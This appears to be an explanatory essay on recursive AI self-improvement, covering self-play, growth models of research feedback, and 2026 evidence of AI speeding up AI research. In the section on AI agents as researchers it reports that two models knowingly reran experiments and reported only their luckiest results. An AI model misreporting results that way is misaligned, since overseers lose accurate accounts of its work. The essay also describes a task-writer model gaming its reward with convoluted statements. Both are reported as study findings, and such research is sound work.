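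Many useful skills don't involve an opponent, so researchers have tried generating new tasks instead. Open-ended search does this without aiming at any final task. POET, which researchers at Uber introduced in 2019, evolves obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers. It alters existing courses, keeps those neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and tries walkers from one course on others. Some walkers mastered courses that the same learning method could not solve when it trained walkers on them directly. But the original system could vary the terrain in only a few ways and eventually ran short of new challenges. A 2020 version that could produce many more kinds of terrain kept generating new challenges for longer.

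One copy of a language model can write tasks for another to solve. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), the solver attempts each new task eight times, and the task-writer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. As the solver improves, old tasks become too easy, and the task-writer has to explore further and string more subtasks together.

In practice, the supply of useful tasks often runs out. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) describes a common pattern in which the solver improves quickly, then collapses after a few rounds as the tasks become trivial or impossible. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) followed a Qwen model through 15 rounds of R-Zero, a method that treats the solver's most common answer as correct. Accuracy on mathematics problems peaked in round 4 and began to decline in round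 9.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues trained a small language model on the questions and answers from each round and measured how much harder the next round's text was to predict. By round 3 the new text was no harder to predict, which suggests that the system had stopped producing anything new. They propose stopping when this measure stays low for two rounds, which would avoid the decline but would not provide new material.

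A model can also get worse in some ways while its score rises. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) cites experiments in which repeated self-training raised Pass@1 but made answers less varied and worsened performance on unfamiliar kinds of problems. Other methods have a built-in limit. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), SPIN, which trains a model against its own previous version, provably converges to the data it started with.

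Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) found in *Survive or Collapse* that checking the tasks matters more than adjusting the rewards. Their task-writer wrote short Python programs, and the solver had to predict what each would print. The original model was right about 14 percent of the time. With a filter that admitted only programs that ran successfully and printed the same output when run twice, accuracy rose to between 67 and 71 percent under every reward they tried. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1 percent under every reward.

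Some of the unfiltered programs printed different results each time they ran, so their tasks had no right answer. A solver rewarded for agreeing with its own other attempts learned to give consistent answers whether or not they were correct. Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a simple artificial language in which every program has exactly one possible result. Without a filter, solvers rewarded for agreement collapsed, but solvers graded against the correct result did not. The rules of chess and Go also guarantee a definite result, which may be one reason self-play has been more dependable in games. Even with the filter, Pu and colleagues found that learning leveled off because the task-writer could produce only a limited number of new kinds of problem.

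Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, kept a system improving for much longer. They used 3,323 mathematical statements in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every proof. For each statement the solver had not yet proved, a second copy of the model, the problem-writer, wrote a related but easier one. When the problem-writer's reward depended only on how often the solver succeeded, its statements became long and convoluted, and over 80 percent ended up as lists of alternatives joined by "or". Keeping the problem-writer fixed didn't work well either, because the solver soon ran out of useful problems.

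Bailey and colleagues therefore added a third copy to judge whether each new statement was clear and relevant to the unsolved one. With this judge, the solver kept proving new statements over 200 rounds. It passed the fitted ceiling of the best ordinary RL method in fewer than 80 rounds, and its own fitted ceiling was 7 percent higher. By the end, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more of the statements than a 671-billion-parameter model could prove in four attempts at each. But the smaller model had trained on those statements and made about 1,600 attempts at each, so the comparison shows what persistent practice on a fixed set of problems can achieve, not that the smaller model was better at mathematics in general.

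## Do gains grow when AI systems improve their successors?

Gains grow from one AI system to the next only if each improvement speeds up research enough to more than offset the rising difficulty of further progress. AI already speeds up AI research. An outside assessment with unusual access to Anthropic's data found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as in the period before October 2025. But a rough calculation from public data suggests that this feedback is about 60 percent as strong as it would need to be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips.

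### Good's argument

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. People now call this process recursive self-improvement.

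Good's conclusion requires more than a machine that can improve on itself. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 percent better, but improvements become harder to find, so the next adds only 5 percent, the one after that 2.5 percent, and so on, halving each time. However many machines follow, none will be more than about 21 percent better than the first. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this objection to Good in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They argue that even full automation of research doesn't guarantee an explosion if ideas become harder to find or if something other than intelligence limits research.

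This kind of feedback is rare in evolution. A bacterium that grows faster than its ancestors is no better at finding the next useful mutation, and in Lenski's experiment the fitter bacteria gained less from each one. The search method itself has evolved a few times, for example when organisms began to recombine their genes, and several of Lenski's populations evolved higher mutation rates. But selection cannot favour a better search method for benefits that have not yet appeared. A variant that raises the mutation rate in bacteria spreads only if it happens to be inherited along with a useful mutation.

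AI companies can work on the search method directly, and they train their models to program, a skill that AI research needs. A model can therefore help a company write and test the methods that produce the next model. The Darwin Gödel Machine has this kind of feedback on a small scale, since its agents edit the code that makes the next edit. In July 2026 OpenAI had its GPT-5.6 Sol model post-train a smaller one, Luna. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher gave Sol a loosely worded request to find the right settings, choose the chips, start the training script and check that it was running properly. This saved people work, but Sol did not invent a better training procedure.

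### When growth speeds up

Economists use a model of innovation by Charles Jones to work out when feedback is strong enough. Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by how little computation developers need to reach a given capability. *A* doubles when they need half as much. By one measure that Cunningham and colleagues give, the computation needed to match the language model GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Let *R* be research effort. Then, apart from a constant,

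growth rate of *A* = *R*<sup>*λ*</sup>*A*<sup>−*β*</sup>

The exponent *λ* measures how much extra effort helps. It is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's results. The exponent *β* measures how quickly progress gets harder as the easier improvements run out. If *β* is 0.5 and effort stays the same, each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>−0.5</sup>, or 0.71.

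Now suppose that AI does the research and that *R* rises in proportion to *A*, because better software lets the same chips do more research. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*<sup>*λ*−*β*</sup>, so it rises over time if *λ* is larger than *β*, that is, if the ratio *λ*/*β* is above 1. If *β* is 0.5 and the ratio is 1.2, *λ* is 0.6, and each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>0.1</sup>, or about 1.07. With the same *β* and a ratio of 0.7, *λ* is 0.35, and each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>−0.15</sup>, or about 0.90.

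| Research effort | Growth rate after each doubling of *A* | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | × 0.71 | 75 years |
| Rises with *A*, *λ*/*β* = 0.7 | × 0.90 | 17 years |
| Rises with *A*, *λ*/*β* = 1 | × 1.00 | 10 years |
| Rises with *A*, *λ*/*β* = 1.2 | × 1.07 | 7.5 years |

With a ratio of 1.2, each doubling takes 7 percent less time than the one before. The doubling times add up to about 15 years, when *A* would become infinite. Something outside the model, such as a physical limit on software efficiency, would have to stop the growth before then. The row for 0.7 matters as much for forecasting, because it shows that AI can speed up AI research a great deal without setting off an explosion. Feedback is too weak there to make gains grow, but ten doublings still take 17 years instead of 75.

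### Estimates of the ratio

The ratio *λ*/*β* is easier to estimate than either exponent. When software improves at a steady rate, growing effort must exactly offset growing difficulty, so *λ*/*β* equals the number of times software doubles for each doubling of effort.

The best-known evidence that ideas become harder to find comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. This doesn't count against an intelligence explosion, though people often cite it that way. Over those four decades, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times and research effort doubled about four times, a ratio of about 5. If the chips themselves had done the research, so that effort rose with chip density, progress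 would have accelerated sharply. For the US economy as a whole, the estimates imply a ratio of only about a third.

Researchers at Epoch AI, including Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, made similar estimates for software in 2024. For each doubling of effort, efficiency doubled about 1.4 times in computer vision and about 0.8 times in the chess program Stockfish. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) use evidence of this kind to argue that feedback could outweigh diminishing returns even without any more chips. Davidson and Houlden then modeled the possible extent of this feedback in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, using a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for the ratio, with 1.2 in the middle. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one,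 and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten.

The evidence for these figures is limited. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that both papers rely heavily on the same Epoch AI estimates, so the papers' agreement adds little evidence. The range they use includes both values that would produce runaway progress and values at which progress would fizzle out. The ratio also compares two growth rates that nobody knows well. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the efficiency of AI software grows 3-fold, 3.5-fold or 10-fold each year. If research effort triples each year, the ratio is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.1, respectively.

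Cunningham and colleagues also calculated the strength of the whole loop without assuming that research effort rises in step with software. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 40 benchmarks into one score, and assumed a return to research of 1. Data on past models suggest that making software 1 percent more efficient adds about 0.065 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Reports of how much coding agents help engineers imply a gain of about 9 percent per point, which is 60 percent of that threshold, the figure given at the start of this section.

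The result depends on uncertain inputs. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls to 7 percent, below the estimated 9 percent, so the loop is already strong enough. Other evidence points the opposite way. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort has been growing faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort has achieved less than the calculation assumes. Cunningham and colleagues think the 9 percent has been rising and don't rule out it passing the threshold soon.

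### Do experiments need scarce computation?

All these estimates come from a period when companies were adding both researchers and chips. If AI replaces only the researchers, the number of experiments companies can run may limit progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research computation in 2024 for the final training of its models, and most of the rest for experiments.

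In one estimate, computation accounts for roughly two thirds of the cost of developing a model and people for one third. If they contribute to research effort in the same proportions, the simplest model of how they combine implies that a ratio of 1.2 falls to 0.4 when AI multiplies the researchers but the computation for experiments stays fixed. Growth would then slow, because 0.4 is well below 1.

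Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a company can run 100 experiments a month and the efficiency of training doubles, it can run 200 with the same chips. The number of experiments then rises with *A* too, and the ratio goes back up to 1.2. The reply works if researchers can reliably learn from small experiments what will help a large model. If they have to test each idea at close to the size of the newest models, and those models keep using all the company's chips, better software makes the models more capable but doesn't allow more tests.

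In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily staff and chips can replace each other in AI research, using data on how AI companies shifted their spending between the two as prices changed. They found that staff and chips could replace each other easily when they counted all research computation alike, but hardly at all when they counted only how many experiments of nearly full size a company could run. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

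Another obstacle is that training a leading model from scratch takes months. Eth and Davidson suggest that developers could use efficiency gains to shorten the runs. If software becomes four times as efficient, developers could train the same model in about three weeks instead of three months. But efficiency gains used to shorten a run can't also be used to make the model better, so shorter cycles mean smaller improvements per cycle.

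### AI agents as researchers

Several tests in 2026 gave AI agents research to do by themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the most direct one, in which Epoch AI asked whether agents could invent a training method as good as SDPO, which people had recently found. SDPO is the form of self-distillation that learns from error messages. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, each had 3,000 hours of chip time to beat a strong existing method.

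Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain by a generous measure, but its method made training much slower. With equal training time, it achieved 15 percent, apparently by copying earlier techniques. Fable 5's method gave no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the luckiest results, although their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate their scores. Newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper did better but still didn't match SDPO's gain, so carrying out an idea was difficult as well as coming up with one.

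The test covers only one invention, which Epoch AI chose because it had worked. Most human researchers trying to beat a strong method in a limited time would also fail to match a successful published paper. The result is therefore good evidence that these agents could not produce such advances on demand, but weaker evidence of how they compare with a typical researcher.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents more freedom in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers and had it write its own paper on each, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional chip time. The researchers who wrote the original papers then scored the agent's papers as conference submissions. One received 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

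The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the eleven colleagues who had predicted whether the agents would get stuck on errors said they would. The agents' judgement was much worse than their engineering. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, and both finished with more than half of their budget unspent. The AI reviewers they consulted found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same ways.

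Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The AI reviews were mostly accurate, which suggests that developers could use them as a reward in RL. But as Kirgis and colleagues point out, the AI reviewers saw only bad papers, so nobody knows whether they would recognise a good one.

Agents do much better when a computer can score the result. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) that agents had reduced ten measurable faults, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Agents have also beaten a human baseline at making a small language model train faster. In both cases the agents could try something, check the score and try again, as AlphaEvolve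 does.

Company data show the same unevenness in everyday work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of agents working alone on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 percent between March and October. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models.

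When AI's abilities are uneven, progress can surge and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues describe two necessary processes whose costs add up. If AI makes only one of them cheaper, the other soon accounts for nearly all the cost, and progress resumes only when AI can improve that one too. If choosing good research questions is the process AI can't yet improve, rapid gains in engineering will advance research only to a limited extent.

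### Is AI progress already accelerating?

Measured capability has risen quickly for years. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) tracks the length of tasks that leading models complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. That length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by early 2026. Growth of roughly tenfold a year is very fast, but it is accelerating only if the factor itself increases. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of that trend.

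METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, looked for acceleration inside Anthropic. METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, interviewing employees and examining data on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's main finding that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it.

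The size of the effect depends on the analysis. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

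Anthropic's employees reported much larger effects. In informal polls, those who used the strongest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, though METR treats this as very weak evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Even if the twelvefold gain were real, the pace of progress might only double. If AI made 55 percent of the research cycle 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole cycle would run about twice as fast. OpenAI's researchers valued their coding agents more modestly when asked what they would trade to keep them for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's staff, which implies that six people with agents are worth about ten without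 them.

A faster trend would not by itself show feedback, because AI companies have also been spending more. In the growth model with a ratio of 1.2, even if people do all the research, software improves 3.7-fold a year if research effort triples each year and 6.9-fold if it grows fivefold. Revenue helps pay for that effort, and revenue growth has sped up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

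More computation for training also raises the index directly. According to the figures Cunningham and colleagues use, a tripling of software efficiency adds about 7 points a year, and the usual four- to fivefold growth in training computation adds 9 or 10. The total is slightly more than the observed 14 points a year. Larger training runs therefore probably produced more than half of the past trend.

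METR is confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training computation, the most obvious explanation other than AI. Other explanations remain possible, such as more chips for experiments. The part due to AI also mixes two causes. Research speeds up when the AI improves, which is feedback, and also when a company uses the AI far more, as OpenAI did with its coding agents. The second cause is limited, because a company cannot keep raising the share of its computation that it gives to agents 100-fold every six months.

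AI improvements can lead to further improvements and still die out. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this feedback like the spread of a disease and derives a reproduction number for improvements. If the number is 0.6, an advance worth 10 points leads to 6 more in the next development cycle, then 3.6, and the total approaches 25. If the number is 1.1, the 10 points lead to 11, then 12.1, and the gains keep growing. The two cases are hard to tell apart in the first few cycles. The paper notes that progress can be fast below the threshold of 1, and that a system can cross the threshold before anyone sees progress accelerate.

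The acceleration may also be limited to tasks that computers can check, which make up most of what these indexes measure. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that score highest on Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee. Cunningham and colleagues show that such narrow abilities alone could sustain the loop if they are the ones that improve AI software, while the rest of the economy changes much more slowly.

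### What forecasters expect

In Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a simple extrapolation of METR's results puts fully recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no clear bottleneck. METR said this about the next twelve months, but it also said that it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and was not confident in the conclusion. The extrapolation can't date the event to within a year, because it rests on one year at one company and has a plausible range that runs from a slight speed-up to nearly a tripling.

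In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked three AI researchers what the most likely technical reason would be if superintelligence had not transformed the world by 2036 (*AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra said that models might become excellent at everything people build a test or practice environment for, without those skills carrying over to the real world. Millidge thought this unlikely, because RL already produces some general skills. John Schulman of Thinking Machines Lab expected models' weakest skills, such as judgement and checking their own work, to keep holding up research, so that a model which writes vastly more code than a person doesn't make that person 100 times as productive. Charlie O'Neill of Baseten said the answer depends on how far today's methods are from the best learner that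 could run on a chip, and that if those methods are near a limit of their own, millions of automated researchers might only refine them.

Patel has since come to expect faster progress. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November 2026, Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI advanced in mathematics. That advance is strong evidence that AI can find deep ideas, not just carry out instructions. But a computer can check a proof in seconds, while testing whether a new training method works at full scale can take months and many chips.

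Erdil, who helped produce the estimates that Eth and Davidson rely on, expects a longer wait. In a debate Patel hosted in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that research needs experiments, equipment and data as well as thought, so shortages of these would soon limit what a huge supply of thought could achieve. On that view, AI would have to spread through the economy and pay for more chips and data before its gains could keep growing.
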